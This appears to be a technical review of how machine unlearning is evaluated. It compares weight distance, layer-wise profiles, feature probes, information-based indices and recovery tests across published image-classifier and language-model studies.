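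They tested UNSIR, fine-tuning on the retained images, and four other methods. Random Labels trains the model on the forgotten images with wrong labels, and Bad Teacher trains it to imitate an incompetent model on those images. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) shrinks the weights that matter most to the forgotten data, and LFSSD is a variant of SSD.

The distance in the table is the norm of the difference between the unlearned and retrained models' weights, taken over the whole network. The gaps are the unlearned model's accuracy minus the retrained model's, in percentage points. Because the retrained model's forget accuracy is zero, the forget gap equals the unlearned model's forget accuracy.

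| Method | ResNet-18 distance | Forget gap | Retain gap | ViT distance | Forget gap | Retain gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 31.52 | 29.22 | 2.52 | 105.29 | 0.03 | −22.66 |
| SSD | 31.55 | 1.97 | −9.14 | 63.38 | 0.00 | −2.40 |
| LFSSD | 31.56 | 0.00 | −3.66 | 86.77 | 0.00 | −3.88 |
| Bad Teacher | 31.72 | 0.26 | −2.35 | 33.97 | 17.90 | −0.88 |
| Random Labels | 31.98 | 0.00 | 2.58 | 36.92 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
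| UNSIR | 32.25 | 89.44 | 2.51 | 39.38 | 35.52 | −0.31 |

On ResNet-18, all six distances lie between 31.52 and 32.25, while the forget gap ranges from 0.00 to 89.44 points. UNSIR left the forgotten person almost fully recognisable, yet it is only 0.27 further from the retrained model than Random Labels, which reduced forget accuracy to zero. Fine-tuning is the closest to the retrained model but still recognises the person in 29% of the test images.

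Most of the distance was probably there before unlearning began. Andreou and colleagues do not report how far the original model was from the retrained one, but suppose the distance was 31.5. If unlearning then moved the weights by 7 at right angles to the direction of the retrained model, the new distance would be $\sqrt{31.5^2 + 7^2}$, or about 32.3, so even a fairly large edit would barely change the distance.

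On the ViT, the methods' distances from the retrained model vary widely, but a shorter distance does not mean better forgetting. Bad Teacher is nearest to the retrained model and has a forget gap of 17.90 points. Fine-tuning is furthest away and has a gap of only 0.03, although it loses 22.66 points of retain accuracy. Distance is more closely related to the loss of retain accuracy, since the three methods furthest from the retrained model also lost the most, in the same order.

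Andreou and colleagues do not draw these conclusions. They published the results to demonstrate their software, not to rank the methods, and the comparison of their columns was made for this report.

Andreou and colleagues used only one unlearning seed per training run, and in that case the software gives the original and retrained models the same seed. The ResNet-18 pairs therefore began from the same initial weights, which removes one source of distance, but their training batches differed. Andreou and colleagues do not report the distance between two models trained on the same data with different seeds.

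They also tried removing 0.1% of the training images, drawn from all 105 people. That is fewer than 18 photographs, while the average person in the dataset has 167. Yet the ResNet-18 distances were larger, averaging between 37.70 and 42.11 and varying by 8 or 9 from seed to seed. The amount of data removed evidently does not determine the distance.

### When a distance carries a guarantee

Weight distance can support a mathematical guarantee if the operator adds enough noise. Suppose the unlearned and retrained models are $d$ apart, and the operator adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight of both. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two resulting distributions is

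$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

This is the simplest case of a bound from Golatkar and colleagues, which pairs runs that share a seed and averages over seeds. At 0.5 nats, $\sigma$ equals $d$, and someone who knew both noise-free models could still correctly guess which one a noisy copy came from about 69% of the time.

Hiding the distances reported in published work would take a very large amount of noise. After UNSIR removed one class from AllCNN, the unlearned model's weights were 92.5 away from the retrained model's, so even a guarantee of 0.5 nats would require noise with a standard deviation of 92.5 on every weight. In a network with a million weights, the noise vector would be about 92,500 long, a thousand times the distance it was meant to hide, and the network would be useless. With a smaller $\sigma$ of 0.01, the divergence would be about 43 million nats, which is too large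 to guarantee anything.

Golatkar and colleagues recognise that heavy noise makes a model useless. Their method first moves the weights closer to where retraining would have put them, then shapes the noise to harm the retained classes as little as possible. Even so, in the UNSIR experiments with ResNet-18, the method reduced forget accuracy to zero but left retain accuracy at 10.85%, about the same as guessing among nine classes.

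*Unrolling SGD* offers a different guarantee, based on verification error, the distance between an unlearned model and a retrained one. Thudi and colleagues assume that numerical noise affects the final weights of each training run. They prove that the average verification error then limits how much the probability density of the unlearned weights can differ from that of the retrained weights. The proof applies to unlearning updates that depend only on the initial weights and the order of the data, so it does not cover UNSIR, which computes its update from the finished model. If the noise is Gaussian, the limit is also informative only when the error is not much larger than the noise's standard deviation, which is hard to achieve because numerical noise is small.

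Thudi and colleagues also show why verification error is hard to reduce. Take two training steps with learning rate $\eta$. Let $g_0$ and $g_1$ be the gradients for the first and second image, and $H_1$ the matrix of second derivatives of the error on the second image, all calculated at the initial weights $w_0$. Then

$$w_2 \approx w_0 - \eta\,(g_0 + g_1) + \eta^2 H_1 g_0$$

To forget the first image, one can add back $\eta g_0$, which takes little compute. But the last term also contains $g_0$, because the first image changed the weights the model had when it learned from the second. Such terms accumulate over a long training run. When training uses one image at a time, calculating all the terms that involve a particular image takes at least as much compute as training. Thudi and colleagues therefore leave them in place, and unlearning error estimates their size. They also designed a training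 penalty that reduces how far the weights move, so that less of this influence builds up.

Guarantees become practical in simpler models. *The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual definition of certified unlearning, with parameters $\epsilon$ and $\delta$. For any set of possible models, the probability that unlearning produces a member of the set must be at most $e^{\epsilon}$ times the probability that retraining does, plus $\delta$, and the same must hold with unlearning and retraining swapped. In a suitable linear model, training has a single best solution, so one can bound the distance between that solution and an update that takes little compute, then add noise scaled to the bound. Hsu and colleagues note that the leading definitions assume this kind of uniqueness, which may limit their use in more complex models.

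Noise still lowers accuracy in linear models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested certified removal on a linear classifier that used a frozen network's features, and its accuracy was 94.8% with the noise and 96.2% without it. The effect of the noise also depends on how the operator adds it. In *Certifiable Machine Unlearning for Linear Models* (2021), a method that adds noise to the training objective stayed more accurate and closer to the optimal model than one that adds it directly to the weights.

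Some models need no noise. Bhattacharjee and colleagues fit their linear classifiers with a formula that depends on the data only through two sums, so they can delete an image by subtracting its contribution from the sums and solving again. After 1,000 successive deletions, the weights were within $6.8 \times 10^{-10}$ of those from retraining. For these classifiers, a distance near zero does mean that unlearning succeeded. But when the features come from a frozen network, the guarantee does not cover the data that trained that network. With hand-designed features, the guarantee covers every weight, though accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls to 49%.

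### The same weights from different data

Even a distance of zero from a retrained model would not prove which data a model learned from. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) show in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that different datasets can lead to the same weights. Each training step uses only the average gradient over a batch, and another batch may have almost exactly the same average. An owner who wants to avoid retraining can go through the training record and replace every batch that contains the image to be forgotten with one that lacks it but produces nearly the same update. The new record is plausible at every step and does not include the image, but the owner has not changed the model. The researchers call this forging and demonstrate it on standard models and datasets.

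They conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a procedure, which someone has to audit. Certified methods need an audit too, because a certificate is worth little without evidence that the operator ran the certified algorithm. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) likewise describes definitions based on a retrained model as "generally not auditable" and proposes a statistical test of independence instead.

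Forging is harder for a whole class than for a single image. In plain gradient descent, a batch with no images labelled "automobile" always lowers the automobile bias, because making that label less likely reduces the loss on every image in the batch. If any step in the original run raised the bias, no batch from the other nine classes could reproduce that step. The weights can therefore contain evidence that a class was in the training data, but this particular evidence is in the classification head, where an operator can most easily erase it.

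## Which layers changed, and whether the class is still in the features

An unlearned model starts from the original model's weights, so if a layer's distance from the original is exactly zero, the unlearning method did not change that layer. This is the most reliable evidence from a layer-wise profile. It does not depend on random seeds or require a retrained model, and it can reveal shortcuts that cannot be detected from accuracy.

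### Shortcuts in the classification head

*Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies the simplest shortcut, the bias trick. Its baseline, BiasShift, subtracts a constant $\beta$ from the forgotten class's bias. The paper tests BiasShift with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64-by-64 images.

| Dataset | Shift $\beta$ | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy |
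|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 15 | 93.20 → 0.00 | 95.53 → 96.14 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25 | 76.00 → 0.00 | 76.49 → 76.56 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 10 | 52.00 → 0.00 | 65.18 → 65.26 |

BiasShift's layer-wise weight distance on CIFAR-10 is 15 in the head and zero in every other layer, although it looks like an excellent unlearning method by accuracy alone. Retain accuracy rises slightly because the model can no longer classify a retained image as the forgotten class.

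Ordinary training also tends to lower the bias of a class that is absent from the data, so a change in the head is not suspicious in itself. Zheng and colleagues found that retraining and fine-tuning on the retained images both left the biases of three forgotten CIFAR-10 classes well below the others. An outsider who can read the biases may be able to tell which classes are missing. BiasShift is recognizable because it changes only the head.

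More elaborate methods can also work when they change only the head. Gao and colleagues ran several unlearning methods on ResNet-18, once on the whole network and once on the head alone. With one CIFAR-10 class to forget, head-only UNSIR reached 0.00% forget accuracy and 94.48% retain accuracy, slightly better than the whole-network version's 0.48% and 91.84%. Fine-tuning the whole network on the retained images left forget accuracy at 47.67%, while fine-tuning only the head reduced it to zero.

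Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, had already shown that changing only the head can be enough to pass more demanding output tests. They trained only the head of a ResNet-18 to copy the original model's outputs, with the forgotten class's score set to minus infinity. Training took 6.2 seconds. The model beat five published methods on a membership-inference test and came second in how closely its outputs matched a retrained model's.

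An operator can also block a class without changing any weights, and the profile doesn't show this. *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov, 2026) tests logit masking, which sets the forgotten class's score to minus infinity whenever the model runs. Masking leaves the distance at zero in every layer, including the head. On CIFAR-10, the masked ResNet-18 still had 0% forget accuracy and a retain accuracy of 86.82%, compared with 85.96% for a retrained model. An all-zero profile therefore means that any forgetting comes from code outside the weights.

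A profile should also include a comparison of the running averages stored in batch normalisation layers, because these can change during fine-tuning even when the weights are frozen. If the averages match those of the original model and every layer below the head has a distance of zero, the features still contain everything they did before unlearning.

### Testing the features directly

When the deeper layers did change, the profile cannot show whether the class is gone, so someone has to examine the features. Gao and colleagues trained linear probes on the features that feed into the head. They also measured nearest-class-centre accuracy, which requires no training. This method averages the features of each class and assigns every test image to the class with the closest average. In the original CIFAR-10 model, both tests correctly identified about 94% of images from the class to be forgotten.

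Both tests still detected the class after unlearning. Training on random labels reduced forget accuracy to zero, but the linear probe classified 92.49% of the forgotten-class images correctly and the nearest-class-centre test 80.25%. The figures for UNSIR were 85.29% and 62.72%.

Gao and colleagues trace this to a mismatch between the features and the head. Late in training, the features of each class gather tightly around their average, and the head's weight vector for the class points in nearly the same direction as that average, measured from the centre of all the classes. After unlearning, the retained classes still showed this alignment. The forgotten class's images still formed a cluster, but its weight vector no longer pointed towards it. NegGrad, a common unlearning method, raises the model's error on the forgotten images. Gao and colleagues prove that, in an idealised network whose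 features cannot move, this method turns the forgotten class's weight vector to point directly away from its cluster.

They also tracked random-label unlearning as it ran, with airplane as the forgotten class. Forget accuracy dropped to nearly zero within the first few iterations, while scores on both feature tests stayed high throughout.

### Why the retrained model needs the same tests

A successful probe does not prove that the network retains anything from the forgotten images. Suppose a model trained only on the nine classes other than automobile has learned from trucks to detect wheels and windows. Those features also respond to automobiles, and a probe trained on labelled automobiles can learn which combination of them distinguishes an automobile from a truck. The probe learns what an automobile is from its own training images, so the network only has to provide useful features.

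This effect was large in Gao and colleagues' experiments. A linear probe recognised 77.35% of the forgotten-class images from the features of a CIFAR-10 model retrained without that class. On CIFAR-100, the probe recognised 85.20% from the retrained model's features, compared with 75.00% from the features of the original model, which was trained on the class.

UNSIR's 85.29% on CIFAR-10 is therefore only about 8 points above the retrained model's score. NegGrad+, a version of NegGrad that also trains on the retained images, scored 67.09%, about 10 points below the retrained model. Without the retrained model for comparison, both scores would look like failures to forget.

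A retrained model's probe score depends on how researchers train and probe the model. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* also probed retrained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 and recovered 91.8% of the forgotten-class images, 14 points more than Gao and colleagues did. UNSIR's score falls between the two. A probe result is therefore informative only if the same team trained the retrained model with the same settings and probed it in the same way.

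### Whether it matters which layers moved

Features in the late layers are the most specific to particular classes, so unlearning that changes those layers might be expected to remove the class. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency* tested this idea with SalUn, which trains on the forgotten images with random labels but updates only the half of the weights with the largest gradients on those images. For comparison, the researchers also tried updating a random half of the weights and updating all of them.

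They compared features at each depth using centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ and $Y$ hold two models' features for the same images, with one row per image and every column shifted to average zero. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is 1 if one set of features is a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Unlike weight distance, it does not change when the units in a layer are in a different order.

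Unlearning barely changed the features in the first three of ResNet-18's four blocks, but it changed those in the last block a great deal. When SalUn removed the automobile class, the CKA between the original and unlearned features in that block was between 0.55 and 0.59, depending on the seed. But the class was still easy to identify from the features. The researchers averaged the features of five automobile images, and between 96% and 98% of other automobile images were closer to this average than to the averages of the retained classes, compared with about 34% in a retrained model.

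Across all ten classes, this test, called prototype recovery, found 93.2% of forgotten-class images after SalUn, 41.5% after retraining and 25.5% in an untrained network. The gap between SalUn and retraining may be somewhat inflated, because the original models trained for 182 epochs and the retrained ones for only 40, and longer training tends to produce tighter clusters. Changing which weights the method updated made almost no difference to prototype recovery, which was 93.9% with a random half of the weights and 93.6% with all of them.

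The researchers then froze the last block and the head, which left about a quarter of the weights free to change. Forget accuracy fell to between 0% and 4%, but a linear probe still recognised 96.8% of the forgotten-class images on CIFAR-10. The weight profile is the opposite of BiasShift's, with zeros in the last block and the head and changes only in the earlier layers. An unchanged head therefore does not rule out superficial forgetting. The last block's features also changed even though its weights did not, because its inputs had changed, so a layer's zero weight distance has to be interpreted together with the changes in the layers below it.

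The CIFAR-100 results show why one test of the features is not enough. Prototype recovery was 25.5% after both SalUn and retraining, which on its own would suggest complete success. A linear probe recognised 92.5% of the forgotten-class images in the SalUn models and 87.4% in the retrained ones. Changing the late layers had broken up the cluster that prototype recovery depends on, but the class was still separable.

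### Measuring information at every depth

Jeon and colleagues had proposed a measure in 2024 that covers the whole depth of the network and includes the retrained model in its definition. Let $Y$ be 1 for images of the forgotten class and 0 for all others, and let $Z_\ell$ be a model's features at layer $\ell$. The mutual information $I(Z_\ell; Y)$ is how much the features reduce uncertainty about $Y$. To estimate it, they freeze the network up to layer $\ell$, reset the layers above it to random weights, and train those to tell forgotten-class images from the rest. The information difference index compares the unlearned ($u$), retrained ($r$) and original ($o$) models:

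$$\mathrm{IDI} = \frac{\sum_\ell \big( I(Z_\ell^{u}; Y) - I(Z_\ell^{r}; Y) \big)}{\sum_\ell \big( I(Z_\ell^{o}; Y) - I(Z_\ell^{r}; Y) \big)}$$

An index of 0 means that the unlearned model's features hold as much information about the class as a retrained model's, and 1 means they hold as much as the original model's. A negative index means they hold less than a retrained model's. Any method that changes only the head scores 1, because it doesn't change the features.

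Jeon and colleagues also tested two methods from Goel and colleagues that change only the last few layers. EU retrains those layers from random weights, and CF fine-tunes them. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, retraining the last five layers gave an index of 0.528, even though those layers probably moved about as far as they would in a full retraining. Retraining the last ten gave −0.349. Fine-tuning gave 0.675 for five layers and −0.060 for ten.

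Changing more layers helped in both cases, but the result also depended on how they were changed. Jeon and colleagues also removed five classes from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes. Retraining the last ten layers gave an index of −0.051, while fine-tuning the same layers gave 0.608.

Later studies have tried to reduce the compute this kind of test needs. Gao and colleagues object that the index requires a retrained model, which takes a lot of compute to produce. Jeon and colleagues suggest using another unlearned model as the reference when no retrained one exists, but an index of zero then no longer means that the class is as absent as it would be after retraining.

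### Removing the class from the features

If the trouble is that features keep the class, an unlearning method could target the features themselves. Hatami and colleagues do this with DAMP, which edits the weights at five depths without any further training. At each depth, it averages the features of every class and takes the part of the forgotten class's average that no combination of the retained classes' averages can reproduce. Scaled to length 1, this is a direction $q$ that is specific to the forgotten class. DAMP then makes the next layer less sensitive to that direction:

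$$W' = W\,(I - \alpha\, q q^\top)$$

The strength $\alpha$ is $(2a - 1) \cdot \ell / 5$ at depth $\ell$, where $a$ is the accuracy of a probe that separates the forgotten class from the others. With a probe accuracy of 95%, $\alpha$ is 0.18 at the first depth and 0.9 at the last, so DAMP changes the early layers little, and many classes share the features in those layers.

The DAMP paper defines selectivity at each layer as the fall in a probe's ability to detect the forgotten class, minus the fall in another probe's accuracy on the retained classes. For example, if the first falls by 19 points and the second by 5, selectivity is 14 points. After removing cats and dogs from a five-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, most existing methods had weak, near-zero or negative selectivity, and DAMP came closer to the retrained model. DAMP's output accuracy was also good in most settings. On CIFAR-10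 with ResNet-18, its accuracy on the retained classes was 86.20%, against 85.96% for retraining. But when it removed 5% of the classes from a five-layer Tiny-ImageNet model, that accuracy was only 34.68%, about 20 points below retraining.

The selectivity test somewhat favours DAMP because the method removes a direction from feature space, and a linear probe detects information encoded along such directions. Hatami and colleagues acknowledge that DAMP assumes a class is well described by its average, an assumption that may fail for a class with several distinct types of image. A more flexible probe might still detect such a class.

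Hatami and colleagues also suggest that, after unlearning, a network's features for the forgotten class should not look exactly like those for a class it was never trained on. Images of the forgotten class helped shape the early layers, so the network may keep some of the class's low-level features after losing the more abstract ones.

### Recovering the class without images

Since linear probes learn from real images of the forgotten class, it is hard to say how much of their success comes from the network. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, try to recover the class using only the unlearned model and the name of the missing class. Their audit works in feature space:

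1. Draw random feature vectors from a normal distribution and let the head label them.
2. For each retained class, keep the vectors that the head labels most confidently, with their labels.
3. Take the vectors that it labels least confidently, which tend to lie near the boundaries between classes, and relabel them as the forgotten class.
4. Train only the head on both sets, then test it on real images.

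The random vectors do not need to resemble real features. Dehghani and colleagues show that if the average relabelled vector points in broadly the same direction as the average real feature vector, then, to a first approximation, one training step on the relabelled vectors raises the forgotten class's score on real images relative to the other classes.

Their relearning score combines the rise in forget accuracy, $R_f$, with $R_r$, which is 1 minus any loss of retain accuracy:

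$$\mathrm{RS} = \frac{2 R_r R_f}{R_r + R_f}$$

In one case, Bad Teacher was used to remove the horse class. The audit raised forget accuracy from 0% to 99.8%, for a score of 0.95. That score implies that retain accuracy fell by about nine points, so a high score does not rule out a drop in accuracy on the retained classes.

An audit that uses no real images still needs a retrained model as a baseline. On CIFAR-10, the audit raised the average forget accuracy of retrained models from zero to 32.72%, although neither the models nor the audit had used any images of the class. Dehghani and colleagues therefore also report each score minus the retrained model's score for the same class, and treat only a positive difference as strong evidence of residual information.

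Three teams reported CIFAR-10 results with ResNet-18. Each team trained its own models, so only the ranking of methods, not the exact values, can be compared across columns. SCRUB trains a model to match the original's outputs on retained images and depart from them on forgotten ones.

| Model | Information difference index (Jeon and colleagues) | Linear probe, % (Gao and colleagues) | Nearest class centre, % (Gao and colleagues) | Forget accuracy after the audit, % (Dehghani and colleagues) |
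|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0 | 77.35 | 47.06 | 32.72 |
| SCRUB | −0.056 | 74.79 | 55.30 | 33.18 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.671 | 89.71 | 89.63 | 31.98 |
| Random labels | 0.830 | 92.49 | 80.25 | 71.57 |
| SalUn | 0.936 | 92.57 | 93.70 | 80.92 |
| Bad Teacher | 1.014 | – | – | 96.24 |

The tests largely agree. SCRUB is close to the retrained model in most columns, while random labels and SalUn leave much more of the class in the features. The tests disagree on fine-tuning, which does as well as retraining in the audit but badly in the other tests. This may be partly because Gao and colleagues' fine-tuned model still recognised nearly half of the forgotten-class images, whereas Dehghani and colleagues' recognised none.

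These rankings do not hold on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, the audit raised average forget accuracy to 75.00% for SCRUB but only 35.70% for SalUn, compared with 46.70% for the retrained models. Dehghani and colleagues still report a positive difference for SalUn, +0.08, because they give the largest difference found for any class. This is reasonable for a worst-case audit, but the figure does not represent the typical result.

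### Reading small and large distances

DAMP suggests that deep layers may not have to move far to lose a class. Its edit changes a layer's weights by $\alpha \lVert Wq \rVert$. If the layer responds about equally to all $d$ directions in its input, the relative distance is $\alpha / \sqrt{d}$. In ResNet-18, the fourth edit acts on a convolution with 2,304 inputs. At a probe accuracy of 95%, $\alpha$ is 0.72, so the relative distance would be about 0.015. The true figure is probably higher, because a trained layer is likely to respond more strongly than average to a direction that distinguishes a class. Even so, a precise edit could remove most of a layer's sensitivity to the class and barely change the profile.

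Only a distance of zero in every layer below the head is conclusive, and it shows that the features still hold the class. A small distance is grounds for suspicion unless the operator can explain what the edit removed. A large distance rules out a head-only shortcut, but SalUn changed the last block substantially and the class still formed a tight cluster. To find out whether the features still hold the class after a large change, an operator has to probe them and compare the result with that of a retrained model.

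## Whether distance predicts that the class can be recovered

Weight distance takes little compute to measure, so it would still be useful if it predicted how easily further training could bring the class back. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for a link, but its image classifiers had to forget individual images, not whole classes.

### Forgotten images that come back

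Siddiqui and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and chose 500 airplane images to forget, a tenth of the class. They picked atypical images, which a classifier usually labels correctly only if it trained on them. A model retrained without the forgotten images still labels typical airplanes correctly, so typical images could not be used to distinguish recovered knowledge from ordinary generalisation. The retrained model labelled about half of the atypical images correctly.

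Several unlearning methods also reduced accuracy on these images to about 50%. The researchers then trained each model for ten more epochs, at a low learning rate, on the retained images alone. Accuracy on the forgotten images rose to nearly 100% for SCRUB, random labels and Circuit Breakers, a method that pushes a model's features for the forgotten data away from the original ones. The same training left the retrained model at about 50%, so the unlearned models must have kept the information. A simple membership-inference test did not detect this for SCRUB, since it was 51.6% accurate and guessing would give 50%.

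Siddiqui and colleagues measured the Euclidean distance between the original and unlearned weights for twelve methods to explain why some resisted recovery better. SCRUB, random labels and Circuit Breakers moved the weights only a little. Two methods that fine-tune on the retained images while penalising large weights moved them further, and their models recovered less. The models furthest from the original were among the most resistant.

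This evidence is weaker than a measured correlation because it rests on comparing a chart of distances with a chart of recovered accuracy. Siddiqui and colleagues report no correlation coefficient, and they ran each method only once. They also used a single norm for the whole network and left the role of individual layers to future work.

### Linear mode connectivity

Siddiqui and colleagues tried a second predictor, linear mode connectivity, which concerns the models that lie between two others. Mixing the weights of models $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ in varying proportions traces a straight line from one to the other. The models are linearly connected if the loss $L$ stays low all the way along it:

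$$L\big((1-t)\,\theta_1 + t\,\theta_2\big) \le (1-t)\,L(\theta_1) + t\,L(\theta_2) \quad \text{for all } 0 \le t \le 1$$

A rise in loss above this limit is called a barrier. Siddiqui and colleagues plotted accuracy instead of loss, so a barrier appeared as a dip. They found one between the original and retrained models, even though both started from the same initial weights. They also found barriers for the two methods that penalise large weights, but not for SCRUB.

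A barrier can appear for reasons unrelated to forgetting. The network with weights $(3, -1, 1, 5)$ computes the same function as its reordered copy, $(-1, 3, 5, 1)$. Both output 6 for an input of 2 and 10 for an input of −2. The network halfway between them, $(1, 1, 3, 3)$, outputs 12 and 0 for the same inputs. The order of the hidden units can therefore affect connectivity as well as distance.

One of the twelve methods, connectivity-based fine-tuning, deliberately creates a barrier by training the model halfway along the line to perform badly. On CIFAR-10, it produced a larger barrier than the other methods but moved the weights relatively little, and its models resisted recovery less well than models whose weights had moved further. Siddiqui and colleagues concluded that distance was the more reliable predictor, although the method's models resisted recovery on CIFAR-100.

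### Methods that move the weights on purpose

Siddiqui and colleagues also built two methods to increase the distance. Weight Distortion adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then fine-tunes on the retained images. In a network with eleven million weights, the noise alone moves the model by about $0.02 \times \sqrt{11{,}000{,}000}$, or 66. Weight Dist Reg trains the model on the retained images with an added term in the objective that rewards distance from the original model.

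The table compares Weight Distortion with fine-tuning under weight decay. Recovery here means ten further epochs on the retained images alone.

| Method | Unlearning epochs | Accuracy on forgotten images, % | Same, after recovery, % | Test accuracy after recovery, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 1 | 100.00 | 99.99 | 93.71 |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 100 | 41.75 | 66.14 | 92.80 |
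| Weight Distortion | 1 | 43.50 | 61.07 | 90.14 |
| Weight Distortion | 100 | 45.75 | 58.59 | 89.64 |

Noise gave most of its protection after a single epoch, but it lowered test accuracy by about three points. Across all the methods, the most resistant models had the lowest test accuracy. Weight Dist Reg lost its resistance when Siddiqui and colleagues moved it to the larger ResNet-34 without adjusting its settings.

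These results show that some ways of moving the weights make recovery harder, but not that distance itself does. Noise damages everything the network has learned, and the fine-tuning that follows repairs only what the retained images need. That damage could explain the resistance to recovery, with distance as a by-product. Distance can also grow without making recovery harder. Reordering a model's hidden units can move its weights a long way, yet further training would proceed as before, apart from rounding. *WARP* (Maheri, Cadet and colleagues, 2025) uses symmetries of this kind to move unlearned classifiers away from the original with little effect on their predictions.

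### Large distances without forgetting

In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) tested the link between weight distance and recovery in language models and found it much weaker. In one control, they added random noise to a 14-billion-parameter model and tested it on multiple-choice questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. The noise moved the weights by 404, close to the 443 of the researchers' own unlearning method. Yet the noisy model had forgotten almost nothing, answering 56.2% of the questions correctly, against 58.3% for the reference model. Further training on retained text then lowered its accuracy by 2.7 points, so it seemed to recover nothing, but it had lost little knowledge that could be recovered.

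Chen and colleagues ran most of their experiments on TOFU, a benchmark in which models learn facts about invented people and must then forget some of them. They measured recovery by the rise in extraction strength, the share of an answer that a model can complete word for word once it has the beginning. A model that must be given the first 30% of an answer to complete the rest scores 0.7.

Recovery often differed greatly between models whose weights had moved similar distances. In a one-billion-parameter model, NPO, which trains the model to avoid the forgotten answers, moved the weights by 0.75 on average. RMU, which alters internal features, moved them by 0.77. Extraction strength later rose by 0.12 for NPO and 0.42 for RMU.

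Distance and recovery can increase together. When the share of people to forget grew from 1% to 10%, NPO's distance grew from 0.35 to 1.07, and the rise in extraction strength after training on forgotten and retained text grew from 0.08 to 0.30. The amount of forgotten text in the recovery test also grew, which may explain part of this. Either way, a larger distance can reflect a request to forget more people rather than more thorough removal.

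### Which weights changed

Chen and colleagues argue that recovery depends on where the changes fall. Their forget–retain alignment gap (FRAG) rates each weight's importance to the forgotten material by multiplying its size by a ratio: how strongly its input responds to forgotten text, divided by how strongly it responds to retained text. Inverting the ratio gives its importance to the retained material. If $F$ and $R$ are the two lists of importance values, and $D$ is the list of squared weight changes, the score is

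$$\mathrm{FRAG} = \cos(F, D) - \cos(R, D)$$

The cosine is 1 when two lists are proportional and 0 when they have no overlap. A high score therefore means that the large changes were concentrated in the weights that matter for the forgotten material. Random noise affects these weights and the others equally, so the two terms nearly cancel. Without the second term, the noisy model would have scored 0.38, above the 0.22 of the researchers' own method.

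The score could plausibly work because the gradient for a weight is proportional to the activation of its input. If retained text never activates an input, training on that text cannot change that input's weights, so any change that unlearning made to them will survive. The argument weakens when the further training includes forgotten text, which activates those inputs again.

Chen and colleagues used that harder test for their main comparison of 30 usable models, spanning five methods, three request sizes and two language model sizes. The table gives rank correlations with recovery, where −1 would mean that models with higher distances or scores always recovered less. The researchers had built one of the methods, Forget–Retain Pruning (FRP), on the same idea as the score, so they repeated the analysis without FRP.

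| Language models | Distance, all methods | Distance, without FRP | FRAG, all methods | FRAG, without FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | −0.56 | −0.36 | −0.92 | −0.85 |
| 3 billion parameters | −0.17 | +0.13 | −0.72 | −0.71 |
| Both | −0.36 | −0.10 | −0.78 | −0.74 |

Distance had some predictive value in the smaller model and hardly any in the larger one. Combining the two sizes may understate how well distance predicts recovery, since raw distances are not comparable between networks, but this cannot explain the result for the larger model alone. A correlation of −0.36 across 30 models is only about large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation, and these models are not fully independent.

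FRAG did much better. It distinguishes methods that change a few chosen weights from those that change nearly all of them a little, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it ranks the second group only coarsely. Its results also depend heavily on the measure of importance. On 15 of the smaller models, replacing the activation-based measure with each of four alternatives gave correlations from −0.84 to +0.57, compared with −0.92 for the original. Since the chosen measure was the best of five on those models, it may do less well on new ones.

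Linear mode connectivity could not rank the 42 language models unlearned with FRP or with methods that change nearly every weight, because the barrier was zero for all of them.

The results of the recovery tests depended on the optimiser. With plain stochastic gradient descent, hardly anything was recovered from any model, which would have made every method look robust. With AdamW, even FRP, the most resistant method, only slowed recovery. Ten epochs raised extraction strength to 0.75 for FRP, 0.82 for NPO and 0.999 for RMU, compared with 0.37 for a retrained model.

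### Different models in the same low-loss region

*Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (Cheng and Amiri, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that a model's position in weight space shows what it has forgotten. Cheng and Amiri connected pairs of unlearned models with curves, trained so that performance stayed steady along each curve, and tested 16 models on each. Most of their experiments used language models.

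Along one curve between two RMU models trained on news text, the scores for forgetting and retained knowledge barely changed, but the privacy leakage score, which is ideally zero, ranged from −100 to +100. Some models in the same low-loss region were therefore far more exposed to membership inference than others. In a biomedical text classifier, accuracy on the forgotten data stayed stable along a curve while accuracy on the retained data varied substantially.

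Cheng and Amiri also measured forgetting along the straight line between the original model's weights and an unlearned model's. Models could behave much like the original along much of the line, with strong forgetting only in particular stretches, so forgetting was not proportional to distance. A model that has moved half as far as another may therefore have forgotten much less than half as much. These models also stopped reproducing text word for word before they lost the knowledge in it.

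### What carries over to whole classes

The most striking recovery result may not carry over to class unlearning. When Siddiqui and colleagues removed 500 airplane images, the other 4,500 stayed in the training data, so further training kept reinforcing the label "airplane". When the whole class is removed, no retained image has that label, and further training tends to lower the label's score. Forget accuracy could then stay at zero even if the features still held all the information about airplanes.

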